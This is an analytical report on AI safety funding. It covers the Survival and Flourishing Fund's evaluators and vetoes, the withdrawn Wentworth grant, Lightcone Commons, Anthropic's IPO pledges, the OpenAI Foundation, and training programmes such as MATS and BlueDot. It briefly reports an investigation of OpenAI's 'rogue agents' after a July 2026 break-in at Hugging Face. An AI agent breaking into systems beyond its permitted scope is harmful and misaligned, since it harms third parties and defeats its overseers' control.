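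The totals are better evidence of which evaluators had the most influence. The Freedom Track had a quarter of the evaluators but directed 41 per cent of the money in 2025 and 49 per cent in 2026. The Fairness Track had the same number of evaluators but directed 5 per cent and then 13 per cent. The twelve evaluators therefore have unequal influence, and an applicant favoured only by one whom the funders trust little will get a small grant or none.

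The Survival and Flourishing Fund has usually spent more than it predicted. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists several rounds from 2019 to 2024 that exceeded their estimates and none that fell below. Applicants could therefore expect the fund to give more in total than it advertised, but they had little idea who would get the money.

The software cannot correct for evaluators who have too little time or misunderstand their own curves. One of the six Main Track evaluators in 2026 published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer, and this evaluator thinks they read no application in full. Another evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them when challenged.

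SFC replied that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Thirty hours divided among 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, and skimming and meetings would reduce that. The round also took five months from the application deadline to the announcement, a long wait for anyone hoping to respond to events. Speculation grants partly solve that problem, and the fund's speculators approved more than $8 million of them in April and May. Mowshowitz found the critic's specific complaints valid but had a positive view of the fund overall.

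### Who can stop a grant

One enthusiastic evaluator can get a grant recommended, and an evaluator who dislikes the project can only decline to spend money on it. SFC, however, can block the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to make, and may refuse to handle any whose risks seem to outweigh their benefits.

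SFC used this power in 2026. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote in September that SFC had declined to handle some applications that evaluators had recommended, and that the year's process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". According to Manifund's summary, the company does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

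The rule on violence is fairly clear, and few people would object to it. The other rule depends much more on who applies it. An accurate documentary about an AI company's conduct might infuriate its viewers, and a calm essay might mislead its readers. The rule also affects communicators far more than mathematicians, because public discussion is the communicators' job. A filmmaker who wants the fund's support has a reason to tone down a script before submitting it, and outsiders wouldn't know what was cut.

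There is a reasonable case for some rule of this kind. Threats or abuse by one grantee could discredit other groups that share its funders, much as the collapse of FTX harmed groups that had never taken its money. A funder also has no duty to pay for speech it considers harmful. But applicants need to know roughly where the limit lies, and in 2026 even evaluators found the policy hard to follow. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes confusing new eligibility rules, some of them meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects, and argues that the rules wasted evaluators' time, left groups uncertain and risked excluding good projects. SFC's reply corrected several other points but did not address this objection.

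Another evaluator agreed with the complaint in a comment and added that the fund had suggested they not write about their biggest concern until it settled its policy in September. The evaluator agreed. This is a small but direct example of a funder influencing what someone said in public. The fund suggested only a delay, it affected an evaluator rather than a grantee, and the evaluator was free to mention the delay.

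SFC invited outside organisations to form an advisory panel to help it decide about disputed grants. Nine accepted, and four agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposals, roughly one in six in the round. Members could give a positive or negative opinion on each proposal or abstain.

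The panel's opinions do not bind SFC, although early messages to evaluators described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now calls this a miscommunication, for which Ashkie takes responsibility. SFC usually tells evaluators how many panel members were for and against a proposal, but it does not tell them how any particular organisation responded.

SFC deliberately chose organisations that know the field because they work in it, but they may compete with the applicants they assess. In the 2025 round, the fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 for the Center's lobbying arm. Confidentiality lets panel members be frank about a weak proposal, but it prevents an applicant from answering a rival's criticism. If SFC published the grants it blocked and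 its reasons, outsiders could judge whether the panel mostly stopped dangerous projects or mostly rejected projects because they were unfamiliar.

### The withdrawal of John Wentworth's grant

The fund's most public action over someone's speech involved John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2025 the fund recommended $258,000 for his research, with support from the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the simulated average. It recommended another grant to him on 30 September 2026 and publicly withdrew it three days later.

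The fund said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended sum. He no longer appears in the list of 2026 recommendations. The explanation, as Manifund quotes it, gives only the fund's side and does not identify the statements, so it is not enough to judge whether he did anything wrong.

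The fund had previously supported Wentworth's research. It cited his public statements as the reason for withdrawing the new grant and did not criticize the quality of his work. Researchers who depend on the fund now have grounds to think that a remark made elsewhere could lose them a grant, even after it has been announced. In the quoted explanation, the fund also cites its values in general, which are harder to anticipate than a rule against advocating violence.

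The withdrawal probably explains part of the $1.4 million drop in the round's total, but is unlikely to explain all of it unless Wentworth's 2026 recommendation was several times larger than his 2025 one.

### Lightcone Commons and the question of variety

Habryka announced a second version of the procedure, *Lightcone Commons*, in July 2026. Under the platform's two basic rules, participants fund what they value most, and those who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If Ana had $200,000 to give and Ben had $100,000, she would pay two thirds of any grant they both wanted.

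The platform is meant to fix several of the problems evaluators reported at the older fund. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Some funders also appoint regrantors to make immediate grants. If the same project wins funding in the next full round, the first money allocated to it refills the regrantor's budget. Habryka hopes to eventually hold monthly rounds.

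Lightcone Commons also handles controversial projects differently. Participants cannot block one another's grants, so a project that one funder considers inflammatory can still receive support from another. Habryka's organisation may refuse to process a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly.

Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. On the $45 million that Lightcone Commons expects from its first round, the evaluators' fees would come to at most $900,000, or $60,000 each if its fifteen evaluators shared them equally. The work takes many hours, so it makes sense to pay for it. But a percentage fee also rewards evaluators for persuading funders to follow them, which is easier for someone with a well-known blog than for an unknown specialist with better judgment.

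Many of the people involved in Lightcone Commons already had a role in the older Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) named six evaluators, three of whom returned in 2025. One of them, Mowshowitz, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, evaluated for the older fund in 2025 and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has joined Lightcone Commons too, evaluated for the older fund in 2024 and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would do so again in 2026.

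Evaluators can also come from groups that apply for money. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were both Main Track evaluators in the 2025 round, which recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. Only $46,000 of that came from their own track, so there is no sign in this result that they favoured their employer. Still, a newcomer without friends among the evaluators may find it harder to get an application read carefully.

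There are also fewer separate funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. It planned to spend its last $2.8 million mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes its own applications, but its head, Lowe Lundin, is another of the fifteen Lightcone evaluators. Applicants who once had several separate chances at funding may now have some of the same people judging them each time.

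In 2025, groups of evaluators reading the same applications often chose different ones, and Lightcone's freedom to specialise could widen those differences. More evaluators will add variety if they hold different views and funders give the dissenters substantial budgets. Lightcone Commons's first grants will provide a direct test. It had not published any by 1 November, although funders had already decided on at least one. If most of the recipients already have money from Coefficient or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the platform will have made giving easier without supporting many new people or organisations.

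Even a varied group of evaluators would still depend on the same few donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied all the money for the older fund's 2026 Main Round. For Lightcone's first round, Tallinn initially offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI. He gives no figures for their holdings, but if he is right, a crash in AI shares could shrink both funds at once.

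## Gifts from people who got rich at AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could give AI safety thousands of new donors, most of them holding shares in the same company. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). By 4 December the shares were trading at about $120, 45 per cent above the listing price (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

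OpenAI is still a private company, so any figure for the charitable value of its shares rests on what private investors have agreed to pay. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a December memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue first as the company prepares to list in 2027. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

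### How shares become gifts

Anthropic employees can pledge shares through the company's donation programme, which about half the staff have joined. Anthropic adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. A lockup bars most holders from selling for up to 180 days after a listing. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

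Many of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Donors get a tax deduction when the shares go in, and by giving the shares instead of selling them, they also avoid capital gains tax on the rise in value. They later recommend which groups should receive grants. The law sets no minimum for how much each account must pay out a year.

Suppose a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares and Anthropic adds 3,000. The 4,000 shares would have been worth $332,000 at the listing price, about $351,000 at the close on 23 November and about $481,000 on 4 December. A nonprofit receives nothing until the employee recommends a grant, and by then the shares' value may have changed again.

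### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

The table shows the value of Anthropic's three main promises at the listing price. The first two rows rescale a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes reports, and the third comes from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

| Source of money | Value at $83 a share | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, holding 5% of the company's shares | about $70 billion | Governance, timetable and recipients |
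| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | about $66 billion | When employees will recommend grants, and to whom |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $112 billion | Timing, amounts and recipients |

The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright. It may support nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic's board can give the Fund another 2 per cent of Anthropic each time Anthropic's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could first do this at $124.50 a share, about 3 per cent above the price on 4 December.

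The co-founders' pledges are the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set them out in a January 2026 essay, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". According to the company's listing documents, the pledges are voluntary and revocable. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued them in October at the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of them.

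The founders could give away most of their shares and keep control of the company. Sataua explains that a special share gives the seven of them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder keeps a say in how to use it as long as they hold at least 2 per cent of their original shares. Although a separate trust can appoint most of the board, a founder could donate 98 per cent of their original shares to groups that scrutinise AI companies and still help run their own company.

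The sums paid out so far are tiny by comparison. In November, Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to groups including a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Apart from $40 million for a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, none of this is mainly for AI safety.

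### How $370 billion becomes $40 billion a year

The best-known forecast is from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, that would be $37 billion, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounded this to "$40-ish billion" in his interview with Smith.

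The annual figure depends heavily on the payout rate. US private foundations must pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and at that rate annual giving would be $18.5 billion. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, says the wealthy usually give 1 to 1.5 per cent, which would be $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion. Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

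Donors may give faster this time. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an edited discussion between Reich and Berger from July 2026, Reich points out that people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years should want to spend before then. Berger thinks 10 per cent is plausible but calls both the rate and the valuations highly uncertain. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that he also expects these donors to feel more urgency, although few technology executives have so far "managed to empty the safe".

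Rising share prices have already made part of the forecast out of date. At the 4 December price, the three Anthropic promises in the table would be worth about $360 billion, without counting OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because Ransohoff did not include the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced only in October.

The $37 billion would also have to cover every other cause the donors care about, and global health and animal welfare groups are preparing for the money too. But AI safety is a small field, and 5% of the total would give it $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026.

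### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The foundation's three priorities are curing diseases, AI resilience, and support for civil society. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

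Only part of that programme is AI safety work. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much, because by 1 November the foundation had not listed the resilience grants it was finalising in June. Manifund found only three publicly named staff on the resilience team and no way to apply for AI safety funding. The foundation has been hiring experienced people from other funders, including the former head of AI safety at Schmidt Sciences and a Coefficient colleague of Berger's who now leads the foundation's work on disease.

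The foundation also aims to award $1 billion in a year across all its programmes, counting grant agreements it has approved rather than cash it has paid. That goal is less than half of 1 per cent of its stake. Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation under US tax law. The 5 per cent minimum annual payout on a $220 billion stake would then be $11 billion. A foundation whose wealth is in unlisted shares cannot easily raise that much, so OpenAI's listing matters to the foundation's grantees as well as the company's investors.

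The foundation's support for work on model safety creates a conflict of interest, because a group that used the money to test OpenAI's models would be checking a company whose success pays for the group's grants. The foundation could reduce the problem by publishing its grants and letting outside experts choose some of the recipients.

### When critics depend on the share price

The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Its example is the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood Research's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what OpenAI's agents had done. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November.

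That grant came mostly from a Facebook fortune, so the example shows how much scrutiny of AI companies depends on philanthropy, but not that it already depends on AI shares. The worry is that if the next round of money comes from AI shares and a serious accident makes them crash, budgets for investigating AI companies could fall just when the public most needs the investigations. TechCrunch's estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments fell by $12 billion between 19 and 23 November, more than six times what the thirteen funders expected to give in all of 2026.

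Concern about a falling share price could also change what people are willing to publish. A research group that expects gifts of Anthropic shares would lose money if its own findings drove the price down. Even if it never hid a result, it could choose topics less likely to hurt the price or word its conclusions more gently.

Effective altruist groups have learned not to depend too much on one funder, the head of an animal welfare nonprofit told Pollard, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees could provide a wide range of opinions about what to fund. But if they all hold the same shares, their gifts will shrink together if the price falls. Selling shares soon after the lockup ends and putting the proceeds in other investments would protect recipients better than finding more donors at the same company.

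Coefficient and the Astralis Foundation have adopted very different safeguards. When Coefficient or Good Ventures invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it now donates its stake by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient announced the policy in October 2026 so that its AI policy grants would not affect its own finances. Manifund, citing the charity, reports that Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027.

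The policy covers Coefficient's own holdings, not the wealth of the people who give through it. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit they have not named, to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. The transfer removes their personal gain, but the nonprofit may still have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, though Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

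Astralis refuses gifts from major AI companies and their staff, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. This gives its grantees a stronger claim to independence, but it also rules out what may become the field's largest source of new money. Manifund's summary does not mention outside investors, who can own as many shares as an employee, so the ban may not cover them. Astralis had still raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, which shows that a funder can reach a considerable size without gifts from AI companies' staff.

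### Testing whether the money silences critics

On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter.

The Center had reason to avoid offending people with a stake in Anthropic. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.1 million for the Center and its lobbying arm, which was to come from Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. The prospect of further support from him evidently did not stop the Center from attacking the company at a very sensitive moment.

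This is evidence that such money doesn't always buy silence, but Tallinn is an unusual investor. His published funding priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, so he is unlikely to punish a group for criticising an AI company. The fund's grants also reveal little about the Center's other income. And most of the Anthropic staff's wealth was still locked up, so the statement could not show how groups behave once they depend on that money.

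Some of those employees may want to pay for criticism. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), an article hostile to effective altruism, reports that more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July asking the White House to slow their companies down. But signing a general appeal is easier than funding a campaign against one's own employer. Researchers could run a better test after spring 2027 by comparing what groups publish about Anthropic before and after its employees start funding them, using similar groups without that money as a control.

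### Reich and Berger on private wealth and democracy

Even if no donor ever influenced a grantee, a few people would still decide which public problems receive billions of dollars. Reich and Berger have argued about this for about 15 years. Their July discussion was at an event held by Asterisk, a magazine that discloses funding from Coefficient and says it keeps full editorial control.

Reich defines large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". It is therefore a form of power, and in a democracy power deserves scrutiny even when the person who holds it means well. He gives the example of Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a social studies curriculum in Australia or New Zealand while exercising and decided to try it in American schools. Reich has ideas about schools too, but he cannot pay to test them. He also objects that taxpayers subsidise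 these choices, because tax deductions for donations reduce public revenue.

He does not want to abolish philanthropy. He thinks donors can pay for long experiments that governments and markets would not attempt, and should then ask voters or legislators to adopt the ones that work.

Berger sees a billionaire's grant as broadly the same kind of act as a small donation, because both express a person's idea of a good world. He thinks Reich demands too much public justification for private choices. He also argues that democracies neglect people who cannot vote in them. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine have no vote in US elections, and people who would move to a city if it built more homes cannot vote for its council. Reich accepts that donors want to express their values, but asks why that entitles them to tax breaks and limited accountability.

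Reich and Berger also disagree about donor-advised funds. Reich calls them a scandal because donors get the full tax benefit at once, while the firms holding the money earn fees for as long as it stays there. Berger replies that the funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average, far more than foundations must. He considers the tax rules for appreciated shares a bigger problem, since they favour the rich. Reich answers that some individual accounts may sit untouched for decades, which can't be seen from an average. This objection seems especially relevant to newly rich AI employees, who are young and busy.

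Berger's argument about people without votes applies well to AI safety research, which could protect people in other countries and future generations. It is less persuasive for public communication, which tries to change the minds of people who can vote. Reich warns that philanthropy becomes more dangerous to democracy as it gets closer to changing public policy, and a well-funded film about AI laws is closer to that than a vaccine trial. But viewers can reject a film's argument and legislators can ignore it, so donors have more influence over which arguments reach a large audience than over which ones people believe.

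Reich's advice could nevertheless strengthen Coefficient, which is already the field's dominant funder. He says wealthy donors want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He suggests giving through organisations that pool donors' money, and names Coefficient as an example. Berger expects new donors to defer to such organisations "well under 50 percent" of the time.

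## Training programmes: what MATS and BlueDot Impact show about field-building

New donors can do little for AI safety without capable people to fund, and training programmes try to supply those people. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the Coefficient Giving team responsible for attracting talent gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team's biggest grantees include MATS and BlueDot Impact.

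Bergal, who works on that team, argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution. This holds only if the friend would otherwise have done something else, and nobody has good evidence on how often that is true.

### How MATS works

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Fellows spend 12 weeks on research in Berkeley, in London or remotely. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and the help of a research manager. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, according to MATS. The mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such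 as Redwood Research.

The stipend and computing budget alone come to $27,000 per fellow. MATS does not pay its mentors, so its budget leaves out the time of some of the field's busiest researchers.

In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Another 63 went on a waiting list. A language model first removed about 200 applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, and about 800 went through to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. Competition has grown quickly, with completed applications rising from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

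### How BlueDot works

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, which participants take in cohorts. About 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022, and BlueDot now says on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people.

BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, 36 per cent of it from a $25.6 million Coefficient grant. That grant is about as much as BlueDot says it raised from all sources in 2025. BlueDot does not publish a cost per student, but dividing the total raised by the number of people trained gives a ceiling of about $7,100. The true figure must be far lower, because much of the money is still unspent or has gone to grants.

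Manifund counted 1,276 of those grants on 1 November 2026, worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. Only 27 were from before 2026. BlueDot puts the total at $12.6 million. The difference may be its newer seed grants, which Manifund could not count, but BlueDot does not publish a breakdown.

An applicant for a rapid grant of up to $20,000 fills in a 15-minute form and waits five days on average. Career transition grants, for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, usually start at $20,000, can reach $200,000 and take about 12 days. Seed grants for new projects range from $20,000 to $200,000 and take about four weeks. The programme has expanded quickly. Early in 2026, *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* announced a new limit of $10,000 a grant and said staff looked for concrete work in progress, a specific cost holding it back, and a reason to think the work mattered.

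In September, Coefficient handed its career grants programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it. BlueDot can now teach someone about AI safety, pay for their career change, fund their first project and introduce them to larger donors, including Coefficient. This is convenient for newcomers who know nobody in the field, but it also gives students a reason not to argue too hard with the course, since BlueDot may later assess their grant applications. BlueDot made about four grants a day in the first ten months of 2026 with no more than 20 staff, so it can't have examined most of them closely.

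### What participants do afterwards

MATS publishes much more about its alumni than BlueDot does. The table gives the main results for both and, where available, the number of people each figure is based on.

| Evidence | People covered | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, published October 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78% worked on alignment |
| MATS recruitment notice for summer 2026 | Not stated; 446 fellows to date | Not stated | About 80% worked in AI safety or security; about 10% had co-founded an organisation |
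| MATS alumni survey, third quarter of 2025 | 123 | Not stated | Most worked at AI safety organisations |
| MATS records of alumni papers, 2026 | 295 from cohorts 5 to 8 | Not a survey | 69% had published a paper since the programme |
| BlueDot's published claim | Not stated | Not stated | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |

The survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* is the only one in the table with a response rate. In it, 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. But more than half of the alumni did not answer, and people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. If only half of the non-respondents were working on alignment, the true share would be 63 per cent.

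The newer survey reached more people but is harder to use. The response rate would be about 28 per cent if all 446 fellows had received it, but MATS probably invited fewer. In MATS's table, about 101 of the 106 alumni whose cohort it could identify (about 95 per cent) worked at an AI safety organisation, but its written summary puts the share at 50 to 80 per cent or more. MATS treats its results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply.

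The figures on papers are more reliable, because MATS tracks publications without asking alumni to report them. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 203 of the 295 alumni whose last cohort was between the fifth and the eighth had published at least one paper. Only 12 of the 87 from the ninth cohort had, but that cohort had finished about six months earlier. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers, and many useful safety jobs don't produce papers.

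BlueDot's claim is the weakest evidence in the table because it does not define an impactful role or a graduate. Leaving out people who dropped out, for example, would raise the percentage. But a free online course does not need a placement rate as high as that of MATS to be worthwhile, because it costs much less per person.

### What would have happened anyway

As with the Horizon fellowships, some participants would probably have reached the field without help. The following invented example shows how much this matters.

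Suppose a programme trains 100 people at $50,000 each, or $5 million in total, and 80 of them end up working in AI safety. If 50 would have done so anyway, the programme adds 30 people to the field, at a cost of about $167,000 each. If 70 would have done so anyway, it adds only 10, at $500,000 each.

| Would have entered anyway | Additional people per 100 trained | Cost of each additional person |
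|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | $167,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $250,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $500,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $1,000,000 |

The cost per additional person is six times as high in the bottom row as in the top row, even though the programme and its alumni are the same. A donor deciding whether to fund the programme would therefore learn more from an accurate baseline than from another survey of alumni.

MATS has tried to estimate what would have happened without the programme by asking alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines two quite different answers, and few people know what they would have done if MATS had rejected them. About 30 per cent also said they would have taken part without a stipend. This suggests they were very committed, and very committed people are the most likely to have entered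 the field by another route.

Some individual accounts are more persuasive. Marius Hobbhahn paused his PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and later founded Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. A founder can create dozens of jobs, so a few cases like his could justify the cost of training many fellows whose careers MATS did not change. But these accounts cannot show how often that happens, because programmes publicise their successes.

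MATS's leaders also say that their main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if those people would have arrived eventually. That is reasonable when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose all 80 people in the same invented programme would have entered the field anyway, but each arrives six months sooner. The programme then adds no one, but it gains 40 years of work for $5 million, or $125,000 per year. A fair evaluation would have to measure how much sooner people enter the field as well as how many the programme adds.

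A programme can also help a participant get a job without adding anyone to the field, if an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken the job. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. New skills can increase the amount of useful research. A better CV or reference mainly helps one candidate beat another, although it may also make good people easier for employers to find.

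### A better comparison

Applicants who narrowly missed selection would be a much better baseline. They wanted the same career and had similar qualifications, and luck probably decided many of the closest cases. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection data and found that information from applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped to predict who was admitted but not how highly mentors rated them. Only admitted applicants have ratings, so the relationship looks weaker than it would across the whole pool. Even so, applicants just above and just below the cut-off were probably very similar.

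MATS already has most of what a study would need. It keeps application scores, had 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, and has matched admitted applicants' applications to their later papers. Researchers could look up many rejected applicants' current jobs on public profiles, but would need to handle personal data carefully.

A single cohort would be too small to settle the matter. If researchers compared all 126 people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an outcome of 80 per cent from a baseline of 50 per cent, but not from one of 70 per cent. Some rejected applicants also succeed later. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Combining several cohorts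 and programmes would give a clearer answer.

Such a study would measure the effect on borderline applicants, but some programme staff think most of the benefit comes from a few exceptional participants. The results may not apply to them, since a future founder may be very different from the last person admitted. However, exceptional participants are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme.

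In 2026, none of 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, had published outcomes for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. ML4Good, a training programme not among the 17, has since published its own impact assessment and plans to compare its next participants with rejected applicants.

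MATS's leaders have argued against choosing fellows by lottery, because their mentors are volunteers who want to pick the strongest candidates and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are sensible reasons not to run a randomised trial, but MATS could still look up what past applicants did next.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models to estimate the amount of research that field-building programmes produced for their cost. The unit was the quality-adjusted researcher-year, a year of research weighted by how valuable it is likely to be. One year from an excellent researcher could therefore count for more than several from a weak one.

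Holton, who had proposed a similar measure, roughly calculates that if a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces the equivalent of 10 good years, with later work discounted, $1 million buys about 333 quality-adjusted years. Holton found this close to the Center's estimate for Machine Learning Safety Scholars, its course for students.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. If transformative AI arrives soon enough to leave each researcher only three useful years, the figure falls from 333 to 100. If only one in three of those researchers entered the field because of the programme, it falls further, to 33. Donors who disagree only about these two assumptions could therefore differ tenfold on the value of the grant.

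No comparable public model seems to have replaced them. Programmes mostly publish counts and surveys of their alumni, and only one of the 17 gave a full cost per outcome. MATS's leaders say Coefficient has studied the programme's impact in depth several times but never published the results. Coefficient may have good reasons to keep frank judgments of its grantees private, but without those studies outsiders cannot tell whether it has solved the baseline problem or is also relying on alumni's own accounts.

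### What people say drew them in

Coefficient has published more about how people entered the field. In 2020 and 2023, it surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and people early in their careers. Respondents had to name the four most important influences on their careers without choosing from a list.

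Respondents named university groups most often (82 people, or 25 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice (20 per cent), and effective altruism conferences (12 per cent). About 2 per cent named MATS, and about 2 per cent named BlueDot's early online course, but both programmes were much smaller in 2023, so the survey is weak evidence of their effect now. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

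That 60 per cent is good evidence that organised efforts can matter to people's careers, but it does not show how well the average grant works. The survey left out almost everyone who attended a university group and lost interest, or who left because they found the field's culture off-putting. The team also chose respondents partly to evaluate its own grants, and it funded many of the groups a newcomer might meet. Respondents who named a university group may have joined it because they already cared about AI.

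Public writing also mattered. The essays and fiction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had 37 mentions, or 11 per cent, and five other writers had between 3 and 5 per cent each. No YouTube channel appears in the published list of common influences, though some people in the field credit Robert Miles's videos. Bergal thinks that events and programmes can change careers even when they are not outstanding, while written or filmed work must be very good to do the same. A funder who believes this will find it easier to support another workshop than an unproven writer or film-maker.

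### Do graduates help the AI companies?

Some critics worry that training programmes supply staff to the companies whose work they consider dangerous. Three respondents in MATS's 2024 survey said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. A commenter writing for MATS under *The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives a more recent ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. The safety figure generally includes alumni on AI companies' safety teams.

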